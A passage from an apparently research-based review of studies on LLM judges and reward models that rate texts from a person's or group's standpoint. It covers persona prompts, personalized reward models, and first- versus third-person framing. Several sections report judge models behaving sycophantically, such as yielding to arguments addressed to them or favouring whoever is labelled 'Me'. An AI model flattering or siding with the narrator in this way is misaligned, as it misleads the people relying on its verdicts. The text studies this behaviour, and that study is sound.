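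Most of this harm occurred on offensiveness, where the Black profile lowered similarity by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one point in the wrong direction. A profile of a Black woman lowered it by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. On intimacy, the loss for Black annotators was 0.018, and on politeness no minority profile lowered similarity.

The losses are better established than the gains. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt laid out as an interview, in which the model stated its own race or age. This lowered the effect of a profile by 0.020 on average and made it negative for all sixteen groups. The small gains for White annotators and men therefore depended on the wording, but the loss for Black annotators persisted, growing from 0.027 to 0.035 in this comparison. The new wording hardly affected base models, which still showed gains for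 every group.

### A group's view or a general push

A fall in similarity doesn't prove that the judge used a stereotype. In an invented example, annotators as a whole rate the offensiveness of comments at 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black annotators average 0.35, and a judge with no profile averages 0.40. The Black profile then raises the judge's average by 0.05, exactly the difference between Black annotators and annotators as a whole. Because the judge started too high, this correct adjustment moves it to 0.45, twice as far from Black annotators as before.

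A more direct test compares how far a group's average rating lies from that of all annotators with how far the group's profile shifts the judge's ratings. In a faithful judge, the two would be equal. The table gives both for instruction-tuned models, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: judges | Politeness: people | Politeness: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
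| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the matching profile raised the judges' ratings by about 50% more than the actual difference. Women's offensiveness ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than average, but their profile raised the judges' politeness ratings.

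Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that conditioning "shifts ratings, not perspectives". They argue that a profile shifts the judge's ratings in a direction not reliably related to the group, and that similarity improves when the shift happens to correct an existing error. On politeness, judges without a profile averaged 0.38 and people averaged 0.58, so almost any upward shift increased similarity. Only 5 of the 11 race and gender profiles they examined moved the judges in the same direction as the group's real difference. On offensiveness, profiles that raised ratings more tended to lose more similarity (r = −0.93).

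The same account explains much of the base models' success. Without a profile, they rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings. This brought the ratings closer to nearly everyone's, whether or not the profile conveyed anything about the group.

The conclusion is a little too strong, though, because some of the change in ratings may come from having any profile at all. All five profiles in the table raised the judges' politeness ratings. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes whatever the two have in common, much as subtracting the effect of a placebo persona would. Measured this way, the Asian profile lowers politeness ratings by 0.022 relative to the White one, close to the real difference of 0.026. The Black profile raises offensiveness ratings by 0.106 relative to the White one, compared with a real difference of 0.070.

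The judges did poorly on other comparisons. Black annotators rated the emails 0.029 more polite than White annotators did, but judges given Black profiles rated them 0.048 less polite than judges given White profiles. On offensiveness, judges given women's profiles scored 0.043 higher than those given men's, though the real difference was almost zero. The judges got the direction right in six of nine comparisons, which covered Black with White, Asian with White, and women with men on all three tasks. The profiles may carry some information about the groups, but too little for a developer to trust any single profile.

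These averages also can't distinguish a uniform shift, which wouldn't affect training, from a change in the ranking of the comments. Telling them apart would require comparing the judge's choices between texts with the group's.

The human data are limited for this purpose. Each text had about six ratings before the researchers divided them by group, and all three tasks came from one English collection. The judges also gave their ratings as probabilities for a single letter, without writing an assessment first. Refusals were not a problem, since the five letters received at least 99.7% of the probability in instruction-tuned models. But a generative reward model that first writes out what a group might object to could do better or worse.

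### How much a demographic label can reveal

A prompted judge may fail because the label is a poor predictor of how someone will rate a text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They assembled the collection of annotations that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, which also includes tasks on sentiment and conversational safety. They trained Llama 3 8B on these annotations to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's demographics, or from the text and the annotator's identification number.

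Demographics improved predictions when the model had already seen other ratings by the same annotators. The annotators' identification numbers improved predictions much more, and adding demographics to the numbers didn't help further. For annotators who weren't in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The earlier gain came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, which suggests that the model was using the combination to identify individual annotators. So even a model with thousands of examples learned little about how age, race, gender and education relate to ratings. Groups can still differ on average, as Black and White annotators did on offensiveness, but such a difference does little to predict any one member's ratings.

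Adding more labels doesn't reliably help. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five small open models how a person with given attributes would rate a text, and tried every combination of attributes. They measured agreement with human ratings using weighted Cohen's kappa. On toxicity, four of the five models improved with some combination. Mistral-7B's kappa, for instance, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation.

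On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, most models also did best with no profile, although adding race raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.205 to 0.256.

Agreement generally peaked with one to three attributes, and the full profile was never best. Selection explains some of this pattern. Eight attributes allow 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full profile, so short profiles have many more chances to score high by luck. Still, on toxicity, the full profile was significantly worse than the best result for most models, so a longer description doesn't necessarily represent someone better.

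*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also reports that persona prompts often fail for the groups they name. It therefore treats the model's group estimates as rough and corrects them with human ratings, collecting more ratings from the groups where the model does worst. This can improve an estimate of a group's average, but it doesn't show what a particular member would choose.

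### Scalar reward models

The judges so far were general language models. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open scalar reward models on opinion surveys and other data. For each survey question, the reward model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores to shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here r(q, c) is the reward for answer c to question q, and the sum runs over all the answers. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Yang then compared these shares with the answers of real groups of Americans.

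When the prompt named no group, the reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. This result is almost the reverse of the college-educated default that Occhipinti and colleagues found, though this result concerns political and social opinions rather than ratings of texts. The seven models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

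Yang tried three ways of steering the models towards a group. One added a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female." Another told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, and the third added a survey question about the attribute defining the group, with its answer. The tests covered 180 groups.

| Form of the prompt | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.086 |
| Instruction to answer as a member | 0.148 |
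| Survey question and answer | 0.064 |

These effects are small, although all three were statistically significant. They measure how consistently alignment changed, not whether it improved, and most of the models matched the groups better without steering. On a separate test of stereotypes, steering made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Yang found no evidence that any of the methods reliably brought a reward model closer to the group.

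Most of Yang's data date from the third quarter of 2024, and the result may not carry over to generative judges. Ordinary scalar models, unlike SALMON's, are not specially trained to use written instructions, so they may treat "Answer as if you were female" as part of the text they are scoring. Instruction-tuned language models are trained to follow such requests, and they can write down what a person might care about before choosing. The instruction-tuned judges tested by Occhipinti and colleagues did respond to the request, but their judgments often moved in the wrong direction, which suggests that responding is easier than responding correctly.

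### Profiles, stated preferences and past choices

A judge might do better with a fuller description of one person. In an early test, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave GPT-4 a profile of a real person and asked which of two responses that person preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, and 63.5% of the time on OpinionQA, which uses American survey questions.

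The PRISM figure is weak evidence about perspective-taking. When the researchers cut the profile down to the person's religion, GPT-4 was right in 723 of 995 cases, compared with 720 of 991 for the full profile. Many pairs contained one clearly better answer, so it made little difference whose profile the judge had. On the survey questions, the same cut lowered accuracy by about 4.6 points, so the other details in the profile did help there.

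People did about as well as GPT-4 on the survey task. For 300 questions, three outsiders read each profile and guessed how the person had answered. Their majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. The profiles probably didn't contain enough information for either to do much better. GPT-4's certainty ratings partly reflected this. It was right on 80.4% of the survey questions where it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, but only 16% of the survey questions reached that level.

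Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared kinds of personal information on a harder version of PRISM that keeps only the users and comparisons where personal taste matters most. Their system, P-GenRM, is a generative reward model trained for individual users. It reads some of a user's earlier choices, describes the user, writes weighted criteria for the current request, and scores the answers against them. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer the user preferred.

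| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no personal information | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Prompted with demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompted with past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Prompted to infer a persona and criteria first | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained Bradley–Terry model, no personal information | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Demographics added less than a point, about the size of the uncertainty in these figures. Past choices added three or four points, and inferring a persona and criteria from the user's information added six to eight. For a reward model, these gains are faithful changes because the verdicts moved towards what real users had chosen.

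Even so, a reward model given no information about the individual beat every prompted judge. It had been trained on choices by the same population, and learning what these users generally liked helped more than the personal information in the prompts. P-GenRM beat this model by only two or three points.

When P-GenRM judged from the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. The model was therefore using information specific to the user that similar users' preferences did not provide. Using both worked better than using either alone, with accuracy reaching 68.1% when the model made 16 assessments from the user's preferences and 8 from those of similar users.

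Telling the judge directly what someone wants also brought modest gains. On a sample of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 was right 62.4% of the time with no personal information, 63.3% with demographics, and 63.2% with a self-description. Its accuracy was 63.6% with the user's own weights for qualities such as factuality and creativity, and 64.2% with the user's style requirements. Combining the weights and style requirements with an inferred persona gave 66.2%.

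Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found a similar order with trained models. They measured how much each kind of information improved predictions of a person's ratings of texts the model hadn't seen. Examples of the person's past ratings helped most. A *value profile*, a short description of the person's values that a language model inferred from those ratings, kept over 70% of the useful information. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted many answers.

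One advantage of a value profile over a list of past ratings is that the person can read and correct it. If a model inferred from Tom's earlier choices that he disliked all contact with former partners, he could explain that he had only asked Anna for time.

### Imitating individual annotators

A person's past judgments might help the judge only because examples clarify the task. To rule this out, *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also gave the judge examples from a different person. The researchers recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments of paired chatbot answers, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The annotators could prefer either answer or stay neutral. Afterwards they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud.

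The judge then saw between one and eight of an annotator's earlier judgments and predicted new ones. Some prompts included the annotator's spoken reasons, and some included a record of what the annotator clicked and how long they spent on each part. For each prediction, the judge first decided whether the annotator would have a preference and then which answer they would prefer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The figures are averages over four language models from 2024 and 2025.

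| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments and record of clicks | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons helped most, and the record of clicks generally made predictions worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the best result for harmlessness when given eight judgments and their reasons, which raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1%. The same setup raised accuracy on helpfulness from 50.0% to 55.8%. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose this setup from 64 after seeing the results.

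Average accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness when the judge was given a different annotator's examples. The right person's examples had therefore given the judge some information about that person, though not much. Always predicting an annotator's most common answer was about as accurate as the judge. This rule works well for an annotator who is usually neutral, but it would be useless as a reward because it ignores the responses being judged.

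The hardest cases were those where an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened on a little over 20% of pairs. A judge that always followed the majority would get all of these wrong. The judge built by He and colleagues got 36.7% right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness, barely above random guessing. It was also less accurate overall for annotators who often disagreed with the others, the people a standpoint prompt would most need to represent.

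Judges do much better when someone has already written down what a person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a rubric for each user's preferences to judge pairs of answers, and human raters scored the same pairs using the same rubrics. The model and the raters favoured the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The answers were easy to tell apart, with human scores averaging 0.97 for the better ones and 0.12 for the worse ones. The agreement shows only that the model and the raters interpreted the rubrics similarly, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what a person wants.

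## Judging as a participant and judging as an observer

A prompt can give a judge more information about a person, or it can change only the judge's standpoint. "You are Tom, and this message has just arrived" and "Predict how Tom will react to this message" describe the same event from different standpoints. A judge that modeled Tom equally well from both would give the same verdict for both prompts.

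Researchers have varied the judge's position in two ways. Some tell the judge which position to take. If the verdict changes, the judge may only be following the instruction, which may itself be useful. Others give no such instruction and label one of the people in the case "Me", which shows whether the judge takes sides without being told to.

### Deciding whether a reply changed your mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The correct verdict therefore comes from the poster, whose standpoint the judge has to take, which is rare in this field. The researchers made 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts. Each pair contained two replies to the same post, only one of which won a delta.

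Eight language models judged every reply separately. In the first-person condition, the prompt told the model that it had written the post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. In the observer condition, the prompt told the model that it was an impartial outsider and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The two prompts were otherwise almost the same.

The models did badly when judging as the poster. Cohen's kappa with the real posters' verdicts ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies had won a delta, kappa equals 1 minus twice the error rate, so GPT-4o-mini was wrong about 46% of replies and GPT-5.5 about 41%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models had no information about the posters beyond the post itself. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since a poster who changed their mind only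 after further discussion counts as unpersuaded.

All eight models became more resistant when they judged as observers. They missed more of the successful replies and accepted fewer of the failed ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the most.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | As the poster | As an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the reply persuasive | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Recognised a successful reply | 84.0% | 23.6% |
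| Accepted a failed reply | 75.2% | 17.2% |
| Wrong overall | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Gemini gave the same verdict from both positions only 41% of the time, although repeated runs of the first-person prompt agreed at least 96% of the time. Its rate of "persuasive" verdicts fell by 59 points, and 59% of its verdicts changed, so nearly every change was from persuaded to unpersuaded. At the other extreme, GLM-4.7 gave the same verdict from both positions 90% of the time, while repeated runs from one position agreed as little as 87% of the time. Its errors shifted in the same direction as the other models', but changing the position affected its individual verdicts no more than random variation between runs did.

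### A stricter judge or a better one

Gemini was no more accurate as an observer than as a participant. Its kappa fell from about 0.09 to about 0.06 because it made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other.

The change also looks nearly uniform. The log-odds of Gemini calling a reply persuasive fell by 2.8 for successful replies and by 2.7 for failed ones. If the shift were equally even within each pair, both positions would give almost the same preference signal, but averages over thousands of replies can hide changes within pairs.

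The paper argues that the shift was uneven. Across the models, the rate of "persuasive" verdicts fell by 23.5 to 26.0 points for replies that used logical argument, and by 13.9 to 19.7 points for replies that relied on emotion or credibility alone. But the second group made up only about 3% of the replies, fewer than 200, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

The features that predicted the verdicts provide better evidence. Real posters tended to reward replies that brought in new material, whereas models playing the poster preferred replies that stayed close to the original post and were too hard to persuade when that post was long. As observers, the models moved closer to the human pattern on most of the nine features measured, but further from it on two, including the length of the reply. Position therefore had some effect on what the models responded to as well as how strict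 they were, but for Gemini at least, this didn't improve predictions.

The researchers suspect that the first-person prompt makes models too agreeable. It presents the opposing argument as a message to the model, and chat models have a well-documented tendency, known as *sycophancy*, to give way to the person they are talking to. Without that pressure, the models default to predicting that nobody changed their mind. People usually show the opposite pattern, thinking that others are more easily swayed than they are themselves, so the models weren't simply reproducing a human habit.

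The same thing could happen with Anna's message. A judge told "you are Tom" might rate it more favorably than a judge told to predict Tom's reaction, because the message seems addressed to the first judge, and neither verdict would reflect anything about Tom.

### Dilemmas seen through a character's values

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the values of invented characters to determine the right answer, rather than a real person's verdict. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. In one kind of case, a doctor must decide who gets a kidney, and one of the patients is a close friend. Each dilemma comes with a proposed action, one reason for it and one against. GPT-4o drafted 11 descriptions of a "Character A" for each dilemma, 3,795 in all, and human inspectors corrected them.

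Some characters cared about only one of the two reasons. Others cared about both but put one first, or weighed them equally, or had changed their minds. The judge had to decide whether Character A would find the action acceptable and answer yes, no or ambiguous. Three students who didn't know the intended answers agreed with one another almost perfectly (average kappa 0.985), so the descriptions were clear.

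As in a reversal test, opposite verdicts are correct for different characters. The best of the 14 models did well when a character put one reason first, with GPT-5 right 95% of the time and DeepSeek-3.1 97%. When a character was torn because the two reasons counted equally, GPT-5 was right only 24% of the time, DeepSeek-3.1 12% and the best model, Mistral-123B, 63%. The models also kept applying values that a character had given up. When a character had gone from favouring one reason to weighing both, accuracy averaged 43 points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one.

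These failures matter in Tom's case because he may well have mixed feelings about hearing from Anna, or feel differently now than when he asked for distance. A judge could describe both feelings and still return a firm verdict for one side. Some of the reasoning Lee and colleagues examined did this, with a concession that an action "might be acceptable" followed by a plain no.

Lee and colleagues also measured how far a character's values could move the verdict away from the model's default. Take two conflicting values, such as safety and self-esteem. Let p₀ be the model's average verdict with no character in the prompt, on a scale where 0 means always siding with safety and 1 means always siding with self-esteem. Let p_S be the average when the character puts safety first, and p_E the average when the character puts self-esteem first. *Steerability* is then the share of the available distance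 that the model covers:

$$\text{towards safety} = \frac{p_0 - p_S}{p_0} \qquad \text{towards self-esteem} = \frac{p_E - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Suppose the default is 0.30 and the two characters move it to 0.06 and 0.65 (invented numbers). The model moves 80% of the way towards safety but only 50% of the way towards self-esteem, so its default still influences its judgments.

Across models and pairs of values, a stronger default preference for one value went with weaker steering towards the other. The overall correlation was weak (−0.24), but it was stronger for the Qwen (−0.63) and Llama (−0.55) models. It was not statistically significant for the Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Larger models were easier to steer overall, and smaller ones were more lopsided. This roughly fits the earlier sum of u and v, with u having more weight in some families than in others.

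The main experiments used third-person questions about Character A. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the first person, accuracy fell significantly, and the models became harder to steer on most pairs of values. One exception was steering towards safety over self-esteem, which worked better in the first person. Lee and colleagues suggest that training had made safety prominent in the models' own preferences, and that a prompt addressed to "you" drew on those preferences.

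If they are right, the prompt "you are Tom" may produce answers that reflect the model's own judgment more, and Tom's less, than "what would Tom accept?" However, the evidence comes only from reading comprehension, where the correct answer was whatever the description implied and there was no real Character A who could object to the result.

### When a larger shift goes too far

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models follow a profile more strongly when it is in the third person. The researchers gave 12 models a profile made up of answers to a moral questionnaire, presented either as the model's own or as those of "a person". The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each of seven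 moral values, the researchers compared the results for profiles that endorsed the value with those for profiles that rejected it.

The shift was larger in the third person for six of the seven values. GPT-4o also rated the models' brief written reasons as closer to the profile in the third person for five of the seven. A comparison with people suggests that, for at least one value, these results don't mean the models were representing the profile better. The researchers had 100 people answer both questionnaires and compared 30 who mostly endorsed utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the greatest overall benefit, with 30 who didn't.

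| Effect of endorsing utilitarianism | Economic axis (towards the right) | Social axis (towards authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.77 | 1.86 |
| Models, first person | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Models, third person | 2.81 | 2.82 |
| Models, as a strategist courting such a voter | 3.50 | 4.60 |

On the social axis, the first-person models came close to the real difference between people, and the third-person models overshot it by about half. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models' profiles endorsed or rejected every item about utilitarianism, whereas the researchers sorted people by whether they endorsed most of the items, and a more extreme profile should produce a larger shift. For deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences, the third-person shift on the social axis (−1.46) was much closer to the human one (−1.52) than the first-person shift was (−0.68),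 so a larger response to a standpoint is not always an exaggeration.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, found a similar exaggeration. Models chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, with the goal of being informative, kind or both. An earlier study had given people the same goals. Both people and models became franker when told to be informative and gentler when told to be kind, but the models shifted much more. The results are averaged over first-, second- and third-person prompts, so they show the effect of the adopted goal but not whether grammatical person made any difference.

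### Blame for one's own mistakes

*Actor–observer asymmetry* is psychologists' term for a tendency to blame our own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their character. For example, I might blame traffic when I am late but assume you are disorganised when you are late. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same pattern in language models working as agents.

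For the study, GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failed tasks in which the fault could lie either with the agent or with something outside it, such as a vague request. Half the records involved a person and an agent, and the other half involved one agent that planned the work and another that carried it out. Each model judged every record under two prompts that differed only in the role they assigned, which was either the agent that had failed or an outside auditor. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

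In the table, the "human-like" columns show the number of records, out of 100, in which the model blamed circumstances when judging as the actor and blamed the agent when judging as the auditor. The "opposite" columns show the number in which it did the reverse.

| Model | Person and agent: human-like | Person and agent: opposite | Two agents: human-like | Two agents: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
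| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Across the six models tested, the role changed 6% to 39% of verdicts. Random variation should produce changes in both directions about equally often, so the changes in the opposite direction give a rough estimate of the noise. Subtracting them leaves an effect of 4 to 26 percentage points.

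GPT-5.1's steadiness in cases involving a person is weak evidence of fairness, because it blamed the agent from both positions in 94 of the 100 records. A judge that always blames the same party will be perfectly consistent across positions even if it is unfair.

The ambiguous records had no correct verdict, so Li and colleagues built a second test that did. A two-stage system answered questions about financial reports by first retrieving evidence and then reasoning from it. The reasoning agent was at fault if the answer was wrong even though the necessary evidence had been retrieved, but not if that evidence was missing. The judge could also decide that the answer was correct.

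Changing the role still changed the attribution in 18% of cases for QwQ-32B, 20% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for GLM-4.6. In each of these cases, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Showing the model both roles raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.9% for QwQ-32B and slightly lowered it for GLM-4.6.

Training worked better. Li and colleagues taught a small model to write the reaction its role suggested, argue against it, and then draw a conclusion from the evidence, and they rewarded it for finding the true cause. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 71.2%, and its attribution changed with the role in only 12.4% of cases. This training requires knowing the true cause, and a developer can't look up the answer to a question like whether Anna's message was inconsiderate. The bias may matter for a reward model that judges answers generated by the same network, as DeepSeek-V4's does, especially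 if the prompt describes those answers as the judge's own.

### Calling one speaker "Me"

This kind of effect can occur without any instruction about position. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me". They changed nothing else in the conversation and didn't ask the judge to represent anyone. Four language models then judged whether the conversation ended in an attack, who made the attack, and whose behavior was more problematic. In half the tests, the researchers removed the final message, which contained the attack.

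The table shows how often the judges named the real attacker or, for the last question, said there was an attack. The final column compares the two versions with a "Me".

| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who behaved worse? Attack shown | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 12.0 |
| Who behaved worse? Attack removed | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% | 16.5 |
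| Who made the attack? Attack shown | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 6.5 |
| Who made the attack? Attack removed | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% | 8.5 |
| Was there an attack? Attack shown | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% | about 1 |
| Was there an attack? Attack removed | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% | −0.5 |

The label changed judgments of blame by 12.0 to 16.5 points and left the detection of attacks almost unchanged. The effect on blame was larger when the judges had less evidence. In cases where the judge had recognised the attack, labelling the attacker "Me" still lowered the share of verdicts blaming the attacker from 67.7% to 57.7%, so failing to notice the attack doesn't explain the effect on blame.

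Nobody requested this standpoint effect. In the earlier notation, v should be zero when the prompt gives no standpoint, but a two-letter label was enough to change it. This is a problem for reward models because users normally write in the first person. When Anna writes "I miss him", Tom appears only as "him", so a judge with no standpoint in its prompt may already lean towards Anna. A developer could check for this by rewriting the request with both people named and seeing whether the default verdict changes.

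The 12.0 and 16.5 points somewhat overstate the effect, because they add a loss to an apparent gain. Labelling the attacker "Me" lowered the share of verdicts against the attacker by 8.2 points with the attack shown and 9.9 with it removed. The rest comes from cases where someone else was "Me", which a judge could get right more often without reasoning any better. If only two people are talking, a judge that avoids blaming "Me" in these cases has to name the attacker. When judges were asked who made the attack, with the final message removed, this gain was 16.2 points in conversations with two speakers and only 1.1 points in those with six.

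A model might also avoid "Me" because it is an odd item in a list of usernames, rather than out of sympathy for a narrator. "Me" was an answer option in the questions about blame and identity but not in the yes-or-no question about whether an attack occurred, which may partly explain why answers to the yes-or-no question hardly changed. The odd label can't fully explain the results, however, because answers about blame changed almost twice as much as answers about identity. Testing a placebo label such as "Speaker 1" would help show how much it matters.

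The models also varied widely around the average. When the attack was shown, making the attacker "Me" lowered blame by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for gpt-4.1-mini. All four are small or fairly old.

Ordinary variation between runs probably also accounts for a good part of another of the study's figures. With the attack removed, 40.6% of the verdicts that had blamed the attacker no longer did so once the attacker became "Me". But 17.1% of the judges' "yes" answers about whether there was an attack also changed, even though the overall rate of "yes" stayed the same.

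Farzi and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to favour the narrator, much as it teaches them to agree with users. Verdicts alone can't confirm this. Evidence of how grammatical person affects a model's internal processing would be more direct.

### Narrators in ambiguous situations

People also ask chatbots to interpret situations that the available evidence can't resolve, such as a supervisor turning cold. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 such questions about romance, teaching, work and friendship. In half of them the narrator described their own situation, and in the rest someone else's. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24.

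The answers expanded the narrator's tentative reading into a fuller story in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases. They replaced it with a different but equally confident reading in 3 first-person and 6 third-person cases. Both differences are in the same direction as in the "Me" experiment, towards siding with whoever tells the story, but with only 36 answers in each group they could easily be due to chance. One researcher coded all the answers, and the two versions described similar but not identical situations. For example, a first-person question about a cold supervisor might be paired with a third-person question about a distant teacher.

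The more striking result is that only 9 of the 72 answers left the situation open. Position made little difference, since 32 of the 36 first-person answers and 31 of the 36 third-person ones gave advice that presupposed one interpretation. A detached position may make a model less likely to side with the narrator without making it more likely to say that it can't tell, much as the models in *CLASH* gave firm answers for characters who were torn.

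### Ratings by users and ratings on their behalf

Changing a judge's position clearly changes its verdicts, most of all on questions of blame and value. Cases where the change brought the judge's verdicts closer to a real person's are much harder to find. The ideal test of a reward model told to rate as the user would compare three ratings of the same answer: the user's own, the model's from the user's position, and the model's as an outsider. The ChangeMyView experiment has this form, but it concerns persuasion. Studies of user satisfaction include only parts of this comparison.

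*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of users' own ratings. In it, 90 Chinese-speaking users rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips or a course of study. Judges given no information about the user had a rank correlation of only 0.11 to 0.16 with these ratings. A judge given a summary of the user's ratings and complaints from other kinds of task reached 0.37. Both kinds of judge used the same underlying model, Qwen3-8B.

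Part of this gain probably comes from knowing how generous each user is. If Anna usually gives 4s and 5s and Tom usually gives 2s and 3s, a judge that knows this can predict who will give the higher rating without understanding what either of them likes. Reusing the user's rating of the most similar earlier reply gave a correlation of 0.35, almost as high as the judge's. A user's generosity shifts all of their ratings equally, so it cancels out when a reward model compares replies for that user.

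The summary did add information about content, since it helped the judge find the replies that users were unhappy with. On a measure that combines how many of these replies a method finds with how often it is right about them, the judge scored 0.37 and reusing old ratings scored 0.24. But the ordinary judges were not told to rate as the user, so the experiment shows the value of information about a person and does not test the value of the position itself.

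Outsiders' ratings are easier to collect than users' own, but they are a poor substitute. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators both read each of 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. They agreed with each other only 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19), and with two LLM judges 59.0% of the time on average (kappa 0.34). The LLM judges may have learned a typical outsider's opinion, from which individual annotators depart in different directions, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they judged the user's satisfaction better than people did. The annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one LLM judge did so in 0.6% of pairs and the other in 7.4%.

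*PersonaCUABench* (2026) comes closer to the instruction a developer might use. A model played a particular user, gave an AI agent tasks to do on a computer, and rated its satisfaction with the results from 1 to 5. Two human annotators then rated the same results. Each matched the model's rating exactly in about 37% of cases and came within one point in nearly 80%, with weighted kappas of 0.37 and 0.44. But the user was invented and the annotators were outsiders, so there was no real user to say who was right when they disagreed with the model.

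## Instructions to judge impartially

Impartiality is probably the standpoint developers most often ask judges to take, but the word has at least three meanings. When judging answers to Anna's birthday request, being impartial could mean ignoring irrelevant features of the answers, such as their order. It could also mean taking neither Anna's side nor Tom's, or weighing both people's interests as if the judge might turn out to be either of them.

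A judge can be impartial in one of these senses and partial in another. A judge that always picks the answer that best serves the user may be unaffected by order and length and still ignore Tom's interests. One that picks at random favors nobody, but only because it doesn't consider anyone's interests. The usual template, which warns the judge about position and length, covers only indifference to irrelevant features. A developer could test whether the warnings work by deleting them and checking whether the order of the answers then affects the verdict more.

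### Smith's spectator and Rawls's veil

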